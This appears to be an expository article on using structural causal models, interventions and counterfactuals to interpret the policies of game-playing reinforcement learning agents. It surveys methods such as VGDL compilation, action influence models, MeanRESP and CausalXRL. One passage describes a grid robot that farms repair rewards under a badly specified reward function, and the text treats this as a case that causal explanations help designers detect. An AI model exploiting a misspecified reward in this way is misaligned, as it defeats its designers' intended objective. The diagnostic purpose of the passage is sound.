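# Simplified causal models for interpreting the learned policies of game-playing agents

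## Causal models, policies and the meaning of "greedy"

Many game-playing programs, or agents, learn by trial and error. The rule an agent learns for choosing moves is its policy, which is often stored in a neural network with too many numbers for anyone to read. One way to interpret a policy is to treat the agent and its game as a single system of causes and effects, write that system as a set of equations, and simplify the equations until a person can see the agent's strategy. The strategy may be simple, such as taking the nearest worthwhile reward and ignoring a larger one that needs some preparation, and nobody would know this from the agent's score.

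The equations come from the study of causality, where the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed them into a general formalism. The policies come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. *Do Not Marginalize Mechanisms, Rather Consolidate!* (Willig, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) combined the two. It proposed consolidation, a way to remove variables from a causal model while keeping the effects of chosen interventions on them, whereas marginalization loses the interventions along with the variables. The paper then used consolidation to reveal the policy of an agent in a platform game.

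### A small game written as equations

A structural causal model (SCM) has four parts in the standard definition, which *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) applies to learning agents. The first is a set U of exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model. The second is a set V of endogenous variables, whose values the model determines. The third is a set of functions, one for each endogenous variable, of the form v ← f(pa, u), where pa stands for the values of the variable's direct causes inside the model (its "parents") and u for the values of the exogenous variables that directly affect it. The fourth is a probability distribution over the exogenous variables. This distribution is the only source of randomness, because the functions determine every endogenous variable once the exogenous values are fixed.

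Suppose a game has very short levels. A coin worth 3 points lies next to the agent, and a locked chest worth 9 points stands further away. The agent can take the coin, which ends the level, or buy a key for 1 point and try the chest one step later. In half the levels, a guard at the chest turns the agent away, and the point spent on the key is lost. The only exogenous variable is L, a number between 0 and 1 that the level generator draws uniformly at random. The three endogenous variables are the state of the chest S, the agent's action A and the score R.

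- S := guarded if L < 0.5, otherwise clear
- A := coin if S = guarded, key if S = clear
- R := 3 if A = coin; 8 if A = key and S = clear; −1 if A = key and S = guarded

With L = 0.7, the chest is clear, and the agent buys the key and scores 9 − 1 = 8. With L = 0.2, there is a guard, and the agent takes the coin and scores 3.

The causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation includes it, which here gives L → S, S → A, S → R and A → R. The graph shows the direct causes but leaves out the amounts in the equations, so a version of the game with 900 points in the chest would have the same graph. Schooltink and Zennaro (2024) note more generally, in *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions*, that many models share the same graph, though each model has only one.

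An exogenous variable can be visible, although many texts use "exogenous" to mean "hidden". Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee have in mind things like a patient's DNA, which affects recovery but which the physician cannot see. Willig and colleagues use the word for any value that the system's own equations do not control, whether or not it is visible. Their usage suits games better, because a level's layout comes from outside the play and is often fully visible on the screen.

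Unlike an ordinary statistical model, an SCM supports interventions. The operation do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation alone. On the graph, it removes all the arrows that lead into X. So do(A = key) forces the agent to buy the key whatever the state of the chest. The agent then scores 8 in half the levels and −1 in the other half, for an average of 3.5. The operation do(S = clear) removes the guard from every level but leaves the agent's equation in place, so the agent reacts to the clear chest, buys the key and scores 8 each time. Intervening on the agent's action therefore shows the consequences of acting, while intervening on the game shows how the agent chooses. Willig and colleagues also include in the definition of a model the set of allowed interventions, for which the model must give correct answers, so what a simplification can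 leave out depends largely on that set.

### How the policy becomes an equation

In the small game, the second equation is the policy and was given, but a real agent has to learn its policy. The usual definitions are in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), a standard textbook. At each time step, the agent receives a representation of the environment's state and selects an action. One step later, it receives a reward, a single number, and enters a new state. A policy maps each state to the probabilities of selecting each possible action. The agent aims to maximise the expected return, which in the simplest case is the sum of all the rewards until the level ends.

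In one simple training method, the agent plays many levels and keeps the average of the returns that followed each pair of state and action. The small game has four such pairs. If the agent tries each action often enough, the averages approach 3 for the coin in either state, −1 for the key when there is a guard and 8 for the key when there is none. Choosing the action with the higher average in each state then gives the equation for A above. Most games have too many states for a table of averages, so designers instead use a function with adjustable parameters, often a neural network. Training adjusts the parameters to fit the returns the agent received.

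Training, by whatever method, produces a function from what the agent observes to what it does, which is the same kind of object as the other functions in an SCM. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) makes this precise. It starts from a model of a decision problem in which every variable has a function except the decision, whose function an agent must select. In its example, a recommender system chooses which posts to show a user. The posts affect the user's opinions, and posts and opinions together affect the user's clicks. Adding a policy π for choosing posts supplies the missing function and produces an ordinary SCM, to which all the usual definitions of intervention apply. If the policy involves chance, the decision gets its own exogenous variable to supply the randomness. As *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) states formally, the exogenous variables and the policy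 together then uniquely determine the value of every endogenous variable.

The agent and the game are therefore in one graph, and training the agent afresh amounts to replacing one equation with another. The graph also lets us define exactly what it means for an agent to take something into account. Everitt and colleagues say that a policy responds to a variable if some intervention on that variable would change the decision in at least one setting of the outside inputs. The agent in the small game responds to the guard, but an agent that always takes the coin does not, however long the guard is on its screen.

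The assumption that the policy stays fixed during an intervention on the game is sometimes false. *Reasoning about causality in games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extends causal models to games with several players and stresses that strategic players may change their decision rules when the game changes. If they do, an intervention on the game also alters the policy equations. A network that has finished training keeps the same parameters when an experimenter moves the coins, so its policy equation stays fixed. A single fixed equation is the wrong model for an agent that keeps learning during the experiment.

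### Three kinds of question

Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) matches them with the everyday activities of seeing, doing and imagining. In the small game, we can ask one question of each kind about the same purchase of a key, and the three answers differ.

| Kind of question | In the small game | Answer |
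|---|---|---|
| What goes with what? | What is the average score in levels where the agent bought the key? | 8 |
| What happens if we change this? | What is the average score if the agent has to buy the key in every level? | 3.5 |
| What would have happened? | The agent took the coin and scored 3. What would the key have brought in that same level? | −1 |

The first answer is 8 because this agent buys the key only when the chest is clear. The second is the average under do(A = key), where the guard no longer influences the choice. The third comes from Pearl's three-step method, as set out by Hammond and colleagues. The first step is to update beliefs about the outside inputs using what happened. The agent took the coin, so there was a guard, which means L was below 0.5. The second step is to apply the intervention, A = key, and the third is to compute the result in the modified model, which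 is −1.

A record of play is enough to give the first answer but not the other two. Recording the guard as well as the action and the score does not help, because the agent never buys the key when a guard is present, so the record contains nothing about what would happen if it did. Suppose the guard had no effect and the key opened the chest in every level. The agent would play the same way and get the same scores, so the record would be identical. Yet forcing the agent to buy the key would bring an average score of 3.5 in the original game and 8 in this one.

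Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues prove that for almost all SCMs, in a measure-theoretic sense, data from one level do not determine the answers to questions at higher levels. Answering those questions requires either an intervention or some prior knowledge of the equations.

Someone who only observes outcomes can also rank the options in the wrong order, as in a clinic example from Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee. Age, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the outside input. Physicians give treatment 0 to patients at 0.8 or above and treatment 1 to everybody else. A patient recovers if their age is below 0.4 under treatment 0, or below 0.4 − Δ under treatment 1, so treatment 0 is better. Suppose Δ is 0.2. In the clinic's records, nobody on treatment 0 recovers, because all of them are old, while a quarter of those on treatment 1 do, so anyone who learned from the records alone would choose treatment 1. If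 the treatments were assigned regardless of age, the recovery rates would be 40 per cent for treatment 0 and 20 per cent for treatment 1.

Researchers who study game-playing agents have one advantage over physicians because they can often run the game, force an action and see what happens. If they can also replay a level from the same random seed, the outside inputs stay fixed, and a replay with a different action directly answers the third kind of question. But they cannot get the answer from the policy alone. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) makes this point about "why not" questions. Explaining why an agent did not buy the key requires knowing what the key would have led to, and that information is in the equations of the game.

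### Two meanings of "greedy"

In computer science, a greedy procedure is usually one that picks whatever looks best locally or immediately, without considering the better options it may rule out. In reinforcement learning, a greedy policy can instead give up immediate reward for larger rewards later, depending on how much weight the agent gives to later rewards.

Most formulations multiply a reward by a discount factor g (γ in textbooks) for every step of delay. With g = 0 the agent maximizes only the next reward, and Sutton and Barto call it "myopic"; as g approaches 1 the agent becomes more farsighted. At a clear chest, the agent can take the coin and gain 3 now, or take the key, which loses 1 now and gains 9 one step later. The coin is worth 3 whatever the discount factor, and the key is worth 9g − 1. The key is therefore better when 9g − 1 > 3, or when g exceeds 4/9 (about 0.44).

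| Discount factor g | Coin | Key, then chest (9g − 1) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −1 | coin |
| 0.4 | 3 | 2.6 | coin |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | key |
| 0.9 | 3 | 7.1 | key |

In reinforcement learning, a greedy policy picks the action with the highest estimated value, where "value" means long-run return. The estimated value of buying the key therefore includes the later reward from the chest. At g = 0.9, holding the key is worth 9, so buying it is worth −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1, and the greedy policy buys it. The policy looks only one step ahead, but the values it compares include all later rewards. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explains that this is why any policy that is greedy with respect to the optimal values is optimal.

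In the sense that matters for interpreting agents, a greedy strategy values each option by its immediate return and ignores what the option makes possible later. An agent following it compares 3 with −1 and takes the coin. At g = 0.9, the greedy policy and the greedy strategy therefore lead to opposite moves at the same chest, so saying that an agent "acts greedily" is of little use unless the writer specifies which sense is meant. From here on, "greedy strategy" always refers to choosing by immediate return.

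An agent that takes the coin need not have a greedy strategy, though. It might discount future rewards heavily. At g = 0.4, the coin is the right choice by the agent's own objective, but the agent still takes the future into account. If the chest held 11 points, the key would be worth 0.4 × 11 − 1 = 3.4 and the agent would buy it, whereas an agent with a greedy strategy would refuse the key at any prize. Alternatively, the agent's value estimates might be wrong. If training happened to include only guarded chests, it may have learned that buying a key loses a point, and so it takes the coin because it estimates the coin's value to be higher. Watching the agent at one chest cannot distinguish these cases, but changing the prize or the guard might.

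### Why the score does not settle it

The score is even less informative than the play. When half the levels have guards, the agent that buys the key whenever the chest is clear averages 5.5 points, and an agent with a greedy strategy averages 3. But this gap depends on the mix of levels. If every level has a guard, both agents always take the coin and score 3, which is the highest possible score.

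Opposite strategies can also tie. Suppose that four levels in nine have a clear chest. An agent that always takes the coin averages 3. An agent that always buys the key gets 8 in four levels and loses 1 in the other five, for a total of 27 points over nine levels, so it also averages 3. (The fraction 4/9 appears again because a prize that arrives with probability p has the same expected value as one that arrives a step later at discount factor p.) An observer who knew that the best policy averages about 5.2 could tell from these scores that both agents fall short, but not that one never prepares and the other prepares even when it is pointless.

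Good scores leave a similar gap, because an agent gets most of its practice in the situations it meets often, and mistakes in situations it hardly ever meets barely lower its score. Sutton and Barto give the example of TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which plays with exceptional skill. They think it may still make bad decisions in a large fraction of all backgammon positions, because those positions never come up in games against experts.

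## Writing a causal model of a game and its player

The game with the coin and the chest needed only three equations because each level lasted for a single decision. An arcade game updates its state many times a second, and each update can move everything on the screen. Someone who knows how such a game works can still write down its causal model without collecting data, but they first have to make choices that determine which questions about the agent they can answer with the model.

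### Variables, time steps and the edge of the player

The variables could be the pixels on the screen or the objects they depict. Equations for pixels might be exact, but few people want to know how changing one pixel would have changed an agent's action. Most modellers therefore use objects and quantities that people have names for, and a person usually has to pick them. *CausalXRL* (2026) learns its causal graphs from data but still relies on experts to specify the variables.

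The modeller also decides which variables are exogenous. Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, call this a design choice and give the example of a house fire. The fire needs oxygen, but people don't want oxygen given as the cause, so the modeller treats it as fixed background. In a game, the modeller might likewise treat gravity as background and leave the guards as possible causes.

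Variables in a game often affect each other. When a guard chases the agent and the agent runs from the guard, each one's position depends on the other's. Modellers avoid this circularity by giving every variable a separate copy for each time step. The guard's position at step 5 then depends on the agent's position at step 4, and no arrow points back in time.

The length of a step also affects which interventions a model can represent. In the small game, one equation covered both buying the key and trying to open the chest, so the score of 8 combined a cost of 1 with a prize of 9. Splitting the level into two steps adds a variable K for whether the agent holds a key. This allows an intervention that the one-step model can't represent, do(K = yes), which gives the agent a free key while the coin is still there. A greedy agent would then open a clear chest, because it compares 9 with 3, even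 though it would never have bought the key.

Finally, the modeller has to decide what counts as an action. Suppose an agent commands an army. If the model's only action is "attack", the route each soldier takes is part of the game, and the model can't represent the agent's habit of sending soldiers the long way round. If the actions include steering each soldier, the routes are part of the agent's policy.

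### From the rules of the game

The most direct way to get the equations is to take them from the game's rules. The Video Game Description Language (VGDL) is a short, readable format for arcade games that researchers use to test agents on many games through one interface. A VGDL file lists the game's objects, called sprites, and defines the symbols that place them in a level, what happens when two sprites collide, and when the game ends. *Compiling VGDL into Causal Models* (Jiwatode, Rosenhahn and Dockhorn, 2026) translates each part of the file into structural equations. An earlier paper from the same group, *From Gameplay Traces to Game Mechanics* (2026), had already matched the parts of a VGDL file to the parts of an SCM, but it relied on a large language model for the reasoning. The compiler uses fixed translation rules instead.

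Their worked example, "basicgame", has an avatar that the player moves, an enemy that moves at random, some walls and a goal. The sample level is a walled corridor three squares long, containing the avatar, the enemy and the goal in that order. The player wins if the avatar reaches the goal and loses if it meets the enemy.

Each type of sprite supplies equations for what it does when nothing interferes. With t for the current tick of the game's clock, the equations for position are:

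- wall position at t+1 := wall position at t
- enemy position at t+1 := a function of the enemy's position, orientation and velocity at t and a random input
- avatar position at t+1 := a function of the avatar's position, orientation and velocity at t and the player's action

The collision rules then modify these results. The rule "goal avatar > killSprite" removes the goal when the avatar reaches it. In the corresponding equation, the goal is alive at t+1 if, at t, it was alive and no living avatar was on its square. The rule "avatar enemy > killSprite" removes the avatar in the same way. For each way of ending the game, one more equation counts the living sprites of a type and another checks whether the count has reached zero. The player wins when no goals are left and loses when no avatars are left.

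The rule "avatar wall > stepBack" needs more work because it sets the avatar's next position, which the movement equation already sets. An SCM allows only one equation per variable, so a single equation must compute where the move would take the avatar and keep the old position if a wall is there. Jiwatode and colleagues describe movement as a baseline that the collision rules modify, so the equation should compute the move first and then apply the wall rule.

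Suppose sprites move one square per tick and the player presses "right" every time. At tick 0 the avatar is on square 1, the enemy on square 2 and the goal on square 3. If the random input sends the enemy left, the two swap places, and at tick 1 the avatar is on square 2 and the enemy on square 1. The avatar survives because the equation checks whether they are on the same square at the same tick, and they never were. At tick 2 the avatar reaches the goal, and at tick 3 the goal is gone and the player has won. If we instead intervene to set the enemy's position at tick 1 to square 2, the avatar walks into the enemy and is gone at tick 2, and the player loses.

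The avatar walks into the enemy because this model treats the player's action as exogenous, like the random inputs and the level layout, so the key presses stay the same whatever happens to the enemy. A real agent might have stopped or turned round. To find out, the modeller has to make the action endogenous by adding the policy as one more equation, action at t := π(what the agent observes at t). Everitt and colleagues turned a decision problem into an ordinary SCM in the same way. With the policy in the model, moving the enemy can change the agent's action as well as the outcome. If the agent's network keeps information from earlier frames, the model also needs arrows from earlier ticks to the action.

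Even a tiny game produces a large model. If each wall square counts as a separate sprite, the sample level has 12 wall sprites, each with one variable for its position and one for whether it is alive. The walls never change, but they account for 24 of the roughly 38 variables per tick. A level that lasts 100 ticks has about 3,800 variables. Jiwatode and colleagues list this growth as a main limitation, and they expect that games with intricate physics or hidden states will need approximations. They work through basicgame and run no experiments, so nobody has yet measured whether such models help an agent or a person studying one.

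Jiwatode and colleagues also guarantee that the model matches the rules, but only as the VGDL file states them. If the program that runs the game has a bug, or does something the file leaves out, the model will be wrong there. The swap in the corridor is a likely place for such a mismatch, because an engine that checked the path between squares, and not just the squares, would count the swap as a collision.

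### From an expert's drawing

Most commercial games have no such file, but people who know a game well can often say what affects what. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, by Prashan Madumal and colleagues, builds an action influence model by starting from a graph that a person draws and fitting the equations to data while the agent trains. Its main example is a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. This version has nine state variables and four actions.

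Every arrow in the graph is labeled with an action and applies only when the agent takes that action. For example, the arrows from the number of supply depots and the number of barracks to the number of soldiers are both labeled "train offensive unit". A variable therefore has one equation for each action that influences it, whereas an ordinary SCM would have a single equation with the action among its inputs. Variables with no outgoing arrows, such as the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed, represent the rewards.

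During training, the program records the state, action, reward and next state at each step of play. It then fits the equations to these records by regression, using each record to update only the equations for the action the agent took. This takes little extra work, but an equation is reliable only for situations like those in its records. For example, the agent in the small game never buys a key at a guarded chest. An equation fitted only to its play would predict 8 points for buying one there too, but the true score is −1. Including records from early in training, when agents try more things, reduces the problem.

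To answer "why did you do that?", the program starts at the action and follows the arrows until it reaches a reward. It reports only the first and last links of the chain, because a full chain could overwhelm the listener. For "why not?", it also simulates a situation in which the other action would have been the right choice, and reports how this differs from the actual one. For example, somebody asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks. The agent has one depot, and in the simulated situation it has three. The program answers that the agent built the depot to have more of them, because its goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

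The purpose this answer gives the agent comes from the graph. Madumal and colleagues say that their models approximate the environment relative to the agent's actions, and no equation in the model selects an action. They define the chain so that it always ends in a reward. In the small game, the explanation for buying a key would lead from the key through the chest to the points, even if the agent bought a key in every level, whether or not there was a guard. Such explanations make any agent look as if it plans ahead, so they are poorly suited to revealing a greedy strategy. A follow-up method adds a decision tree that represents the agent's policy, but *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists its still hand-crafted causal model as a shortcoming.

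Madumal and colleagues first checked whether the fitted equations could predict an agent's next action. Their program uses each equation to predict a variable's next value, finds the equation that predicts the largest change from the current value, and outputs the action attached to that equation. They assume that an agent following the best policy will take the action with the biggest effect, which they admit is an approximation. They tested the method on six tasks and with three kinds of regression.

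| Task | State variables | Actions | Linear (% correct) | Decision tree (% correct) | Neural network (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 2 | 83.8 | 81.6 | 86.0 |
| MountainCar | 3 | 3 | 69.7 | 57.8 | 69.6 |
| Taxi | 4 | 6 | 68.2 | 74.2 | 67.9 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 4 | 68.4 | 63.7 | 72.1 |
| BipedalWalker | 14 | 4 | 56.9 | 56.4 | 56.7 |
| StarCraft II | 9 | 4 | 94.7 | 91.8 | 91.4 |

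The method did worst on BipedalWalker, a walking robot with continuous actions, which the model cannot handle accurately. The StarCraft II result is well above the 25 per cent that random guessing among four actions would achieve. Always naming the agent's most common action would be a fairer baseline, but Madumal and colleagues do not report that comparison.

They then tested the explanations on 120 people, recruited online and divided evenly into four groups. Everyone watched five 15-second clips of the StarCraft II agent. One group got no explanations, and another got explanations from an older method that names the variables an action is likely to increase. The other two groups got causal explanations, in either a short or a more detailed version. Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next, scoring 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't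 know" and 0 for a wrong answer.

| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal, short version | 10.90 |
| Causal, detailed version | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Participants given the short causal version scored 2.4 points higher than those given no explanation (p = 0.006) and about 2 points higher than those given the older method (p = 0.034). The detailed version was not significantly better than either the older method or no explanation. Mean scores hardly changed when Madumal and colleagues gave no points for "I don't know", so participants given the short version made roughly five and a half correct predictions out of eight, compared with just over four without explanations.

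Participants also rated the short causal explanations on five-point scales as more complete, more satisfying and more sufficiently detailed than those from the older method. Their ratings of how well they understood the agent and how much they trusted it did not differ significantly. The study is good evidence that a causal diagram helps people predict what this agent will do over the next few seconds. It did not test whether the agent built depots for the reason given.

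### From the agent's decision process

Some agents do not learn a policy by trial and error. They have an explicit description of their problem and compute the best policy from it. The usual description is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of:

- a set of states and a set of actions
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- a reward function R(s, a, s′) for each such step
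- a probability distribution over starting states
- a discount factor g between 0 and 1

The best achievable value of a state, V(s), satisfies the equation

V(s) = max over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + g V(s′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states. At a clear chest with g = 0.9, V is 7.1, the value of buying the key. A planning program solves these equations for all states and then picks the best action in each.

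Nashed and colleagues treat this computation as a causal system. In one of their two models, the endogenous variables are the transition probabilities, the rewards, the values of the states and the resulting actions, and the equations are the ones the planner solves. The chest's 9 points are a cause of buying the key in this model, because with 4 points in the chest the key would be worth −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6 and the planner would take the coin. The other model does not treat the rewards and probabilities as endogenous variables. Its three layers are the features of the current situation, the state they determine, and the action that a fixed policy, not necessarily a good one, assigns to that state.

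They use Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of a cause. In simple cases, a feature is a cause of an action if changing the feature would have changed the action. The full definition also covers cases where the action has more than one sufficient reason. Suppose the chest has a guard, the shop has run out of keys, and the agent buys a key only if there is no guard and the shop has keys. Removing the guard alone would not change the agent's move, but removing the guard and restocking the shop would. The guard still counts as a cause, but with a lower responsibility score. The score is 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of other things that must also change. Here n is 1, so the score is 1/2. The MeanRESP algorithm averages such scores over many possible changes.

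One example reveals a hidden strategy. A robot moves around a grid with four goals, worth 80, −50, −40 and 100 points, and must visit a repair station before it breaks down. At one junction it can go left or right. Going left leads to goal 2 with probability 0.6 and otherwise towards goal 1. In one version, the robot loses a point for each repair. It goes left, and MeanRESP identifies the rewards at goals 1 and 3 as the causes, with scores of 0.30 and 0.55. In another version, the robot gains 2 points for each repair. It still goes left, but MeanRESP identifies only the reward at goal 3 as a cause.

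The reward at goal 1 no longer matters because the robot does not plan to go there. It goes to the repair station instead and has itself repaired repeatedly for the points. The robot makes the same move at the junction in both versions, but the list of causes shows that its plan has changed. Nashed and colleagues point out that the changed list could alert a designer to a badly specified reward.

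The exact calculation checks every combination of possible changes, so it becomes very slow as the number of variables grows. Nashed and colleagues also developed a version that checks only a sample of them. They prove that this version never labels a non-cause as a cause, though it can miss real causes.

They also ran two studies with about 200 participants each, using clips of a simulated self-driving car. In the first, people ranked seven explanations of each manoeuvre by how well they would help someone understand it. For explanations based on the current situation, on rewards and on transition probabilities, people preferred the causal version to the same type of explanation from an older method. In the second, people rated explanations from the perspective of either a passenger or a driver who could take over. The two groups' ratings differed significantly only for explanations that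 referred to future states. These results concern people's preferences. The accuracy of the explanations was not in doubt, since the planner's equations were known.

A network trained by trial and error is harder to model. The three-layer model still applies, because an experimenter can change the features of a situation and see what the network does. The model with rewards and values doesn't apply, because the network contains no readable table of either. When a reward changes, a planner's equations have to be solved again, but a trained network keeps its parameters. If the designer halves the prize in the chest and nothing on the screen changes, the network will make the same moves as before, and the new reward will affect its policy only after retraining.

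Nashed and colleagues also say that their method explains why an agent chose an action, not why the action had the outcome it did. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) models how actions lead to outcomes in an MDP. It represents the chance element in each transition as an exogenous noise variable and infers the likely values of the noise from a recorded run. This inference is the first step in Pearl's method for working out what would have happened under different conditions.

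### What each route assumes and how errors show

A model based on a game's rules is accurate only if the program follows them. Errors are fairly easy to find if the experimenter controls the random inputs. The experimenter can run the program and the model from the same layout, with the same key presses and random values, and find the first tick at which they differ. The variable that differs at that tick points to the faulty equation. In the corridor, for example, if the avatar died during the swap, the experimenter would check the equation for its survival.

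Hand-drawn graphs assume more, and their most important assumptions are the missing arrows, because each one rules out a direct effect. The StarCraft II graph has no arrow directly from the number of workers to the number of soldiers. This may be wrong, since workers in the ordinary game gather the minerals that pay for soldiers. An experimenter could check by removing half the workers, keeping the depots and barracks as they are, ordering more soldiers and counting them. If fewer soldiers appear than with all the workers present, the graph needs an arrow from workers to soldiers.

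Madumal and colleagues say that data can test the assumed directions, and recorded play reveals some mistakes. For instance, if the equation for soldiers predicts too many whenever workers are scarce, the model is probably missing something. But if the agent never runs short of workers, the records won't show this error, and it will stay hidden until somebody intervenes. Poor predictions of the agent's actions also suggest a problem, but it could be in the graph, the fitted equations or the assumption that the agent plays well.

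The equations that describe how a planner makes decisions are correct by construction, even if the planner's model of the world is wrong. A robot that underestimates how often it slips still chooses according to its estimate, so an explanation based on that estimate is accurate, even though the robot will slip more often than it planned for. *Causal Explanations for Stochastic Sequential Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that does not assume a particular causal graph. The method samples alternative futures from a model that predicts what will happen next and uses them to rank the causes of a decision, so its explanations depend on the quality of the predictions.

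A sensible-sounding explanation is weak evidence that the causal graph behind it is correct. *Causal Explanations Over Time* (2025) used graphs produced by different statistical methods to explain why Mario, the hero of a platform game, had jumped on an enemy. Two of the methods led to the same explanation, that Mario's previous action had targeted the enemy, but the estimated strength of the effect was 0.056 with one and 0.04 with the other. Both explanations were equally convincing, and only an experiment in the game could show which estimate was closer to the true effect.

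## Learning a causal model from recorded play

Sometimes nobody can write the causal model by hand, because the game has no readable file of rules or because experts know which quantities matter but not how they affect each other. Researchers can instead learn the model from recordings, since a trained agent can play as many games as they want. A program can search the recordings for the arrows of a causal graph and then fit an equation to each one. The reliability of the arrows depends on what the recordings contain, and a skilled agent's play leaves out much of what can happen in the game.

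### Replacing the drawing with a test

Madumal and colleagues needed a person to draw the graph for their action influence models. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) replaces the drawing with a statistical test, though a person still has to name the variables. The possible causes are the agent's action and the variables at one time step, and the possible effects are the variables one step later. The program draws an arrow from a possible cause to a possible effect if the effect still varies with the cause when all the other possible causes stay the same. Neural networks then learn the equations relating causes to effects, with weights that show how much each cause matters under a given action.

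One of their tests was Build-Marine, a StarCraft II exercise in which the agent earns a point for every soldier it produces in 15 minutes. The model has six state variables: the numbers of workers, soldiers, barracks and supply depots, the amount of money, and the game clock. The learned graph matched several rules of the game, such as that barracks require a depot and that soldiers come from barracks. But it had no arrow from workers to money, although workers bring in money by gathering minerals. Yu and colleagues attributed this to the recordings, in which the agent had not tried building extra workers often enough to reveal the effect.

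Without the test, the networks could use every variable, and they gave the clock a weight of about 0.78 as a cause of the number of depots. The agent always builds more depots as the game goes on, so depots and game time rise together. The resulting explanation was that there were four depots because the game time was 140. In an artificial environment with known causes and many misleading correlations, the full method identified the causes with 99.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 90.0 per cent without the test.

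In LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, the program found no causes for the craft coming to rest. Yu and colleagues say that the agent's play gave too few opportunities to discover them. They also conclude that coming to rest is not an important consideration in the agent's policy, but this doesn't follow, because an arrow missing for lack of data is no evidence about what the agent takes into account.

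### How CausalXRL draws an arrow

*CausalXRL*, by Yanming Zhang, Eric Papenhausen and Klaus Mueller, also learns its graph from recordings, but with different variables and a faster procedure. Its main example is MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which two players gather resources, construct buildings and fight on a 16-by-16 grid. Bases produce workers, and barracks produce light, heavy and ranged soldiers. Each player controls many units at once, so Zhang and colleagues want arrows between the quantities a strategist thinks about. They see little use in arrows tied to single actions. An arrow from attacking units to the enemy's base, for instance, would appear whenever those units were destroying the base, which anyone watching could already see.

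The game represents each square with 27 numbers, or 6,912 for the whole grid. Experts replace these with a short list of features, mostly counts such as the number of enemy barracks. Zhang and colleagues suggest having several experts propose features independently, argue about the disputed ones while watching the same clips, and then vote. The program replays many games and saves the features whenever at least one changes. It also rescales each count so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

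Next, the program goes through every ordered pair of features. For example, with blue barracks as the possible cause and blue ranged soldiers as the possible effect, it fits a model that predicts the next change in the number of ranged soldiers from the number of barracks, all the other features and the game clock. The clock is included to prevent the mistake about the depots, where two things seem connected because they happen at the same stage of a game. The model, called Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), adds up the predictions of many small decision trees and produces a range of plausible values as well as a single estimate.

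The program then uses the model to predict the change twice, once with barracks set to 1 and once with barracks set to 0, keeping the other features the same. The difference between the predictions estimates the effect of barracks on ranged soldiers. The program collects many such estimates and draws an arrow if the middle 95 per cent of them, from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile, lies entirely above or entirely below zero. For example, a range from 0.1 to 0.6 produces an arrow. A range from −0.1 to 0.8 has the same midpoint but produces no arrow because it includes zero.

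This rule avoids false arrows but misses some real ones. It tends to miss effects that are positive in some situations and negative in others. As an alternative, Zhang and colleagues suggest sorting the estimates into groups of similar situations and drawing an arrow if any group shows a consistent effect.

The result is the global graph, which covers all the recorded games and shows arrows without strengths. Zhang and colleagues tested how much it depends on the cut-off by redrawing it with the middle 90, 95 and 99 per cent of the estimates. Going from 90 to 95 per cent removed five arrows, and three of them represented basic facts about the game:

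- blue base → blue workers
- red workers → red barracks
- red barracks → red heavy soldiers

Zhang and colleagues advise treating arrows that disappear in this way as weaker or less stable. But heavy soldiers can come only from barracks, so this effect is certain even though the recordings contain only weak evidence for it. The evidence may be weak because some counts hardly vary. If blue has exactly one base in nearly every recorded position, the program has little to compare. A missing arrow in a global graph is therefore poor evidence that one thing has no effect on another.

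### The graph for a single moment

A local graph describes one moment in one game. To build one, the program enters the current feature values into the models it has already fitted, re-estimates the effects and applies the same rule. It labels each arrow with the average estimated effect. Two features can have an arrow between them at one moment and none at another.

In the main example, the agent plays blue. One of its workers is building barracks, while red already has barracks and is producing a heavy soldier. The local graph includes these arrows:

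- blue barracks → blue ranged soldiers (positive)
- blue ranged soldiers → red heavy soldiers (negative)
- blue heavy soldiers → red heavy soldiers (negative)
- blue heavy soldiers → blue ranged soldiers, and the reverse (both negative)

The last two arrows form a loop, which one of the experts in a later study found confusing. Each arrow leads from a current number to a later change, so the causation isn't circular. Zhang and colleagues interpret the loop as a trade-off in what the agent produces. They note that the arrow from ranged soldiers is stronger (−0.88 compared with −0.55) and conclude that a promising plan for blue is to build barracks and then ranged soldiers, to reduce the number of red heavy soldiers. In the game, the new barracks did then produce a ranged soldier, which killed a red heavy soldier. When Zhang and colleagues simulated producing more blue heavy soldiers, one of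 those also killed a red heavy soldier, as the graph predicted.

Both predictions came from a single position, and somebody who knew only the rules might have made them, since both types of soldier can attack. The arrow from barracks to ranged soldiers is more informative because it depends on the agent's choices. Barracks can produce three types of soldier, and if the agent only ever built light soldiers, this arrow would not exist. The graph therefore contains some information about the policy, whereas an action influence model has no equation that selects an action.

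However, the graph does not separate the agent's policy from the rules of the game or from the opponent's policy. The arrow from blue ranged soldiers to red heavy soldiers could mean that the ranged soldiers kill the heavy ones, or that the opponent builds fewer heavy soldiers once it faces ranged ones. The opponent is COAC, a program that won a MicroRTS competition in 2020, and running the same agent against a different opponent would help distinguish the two explanations.

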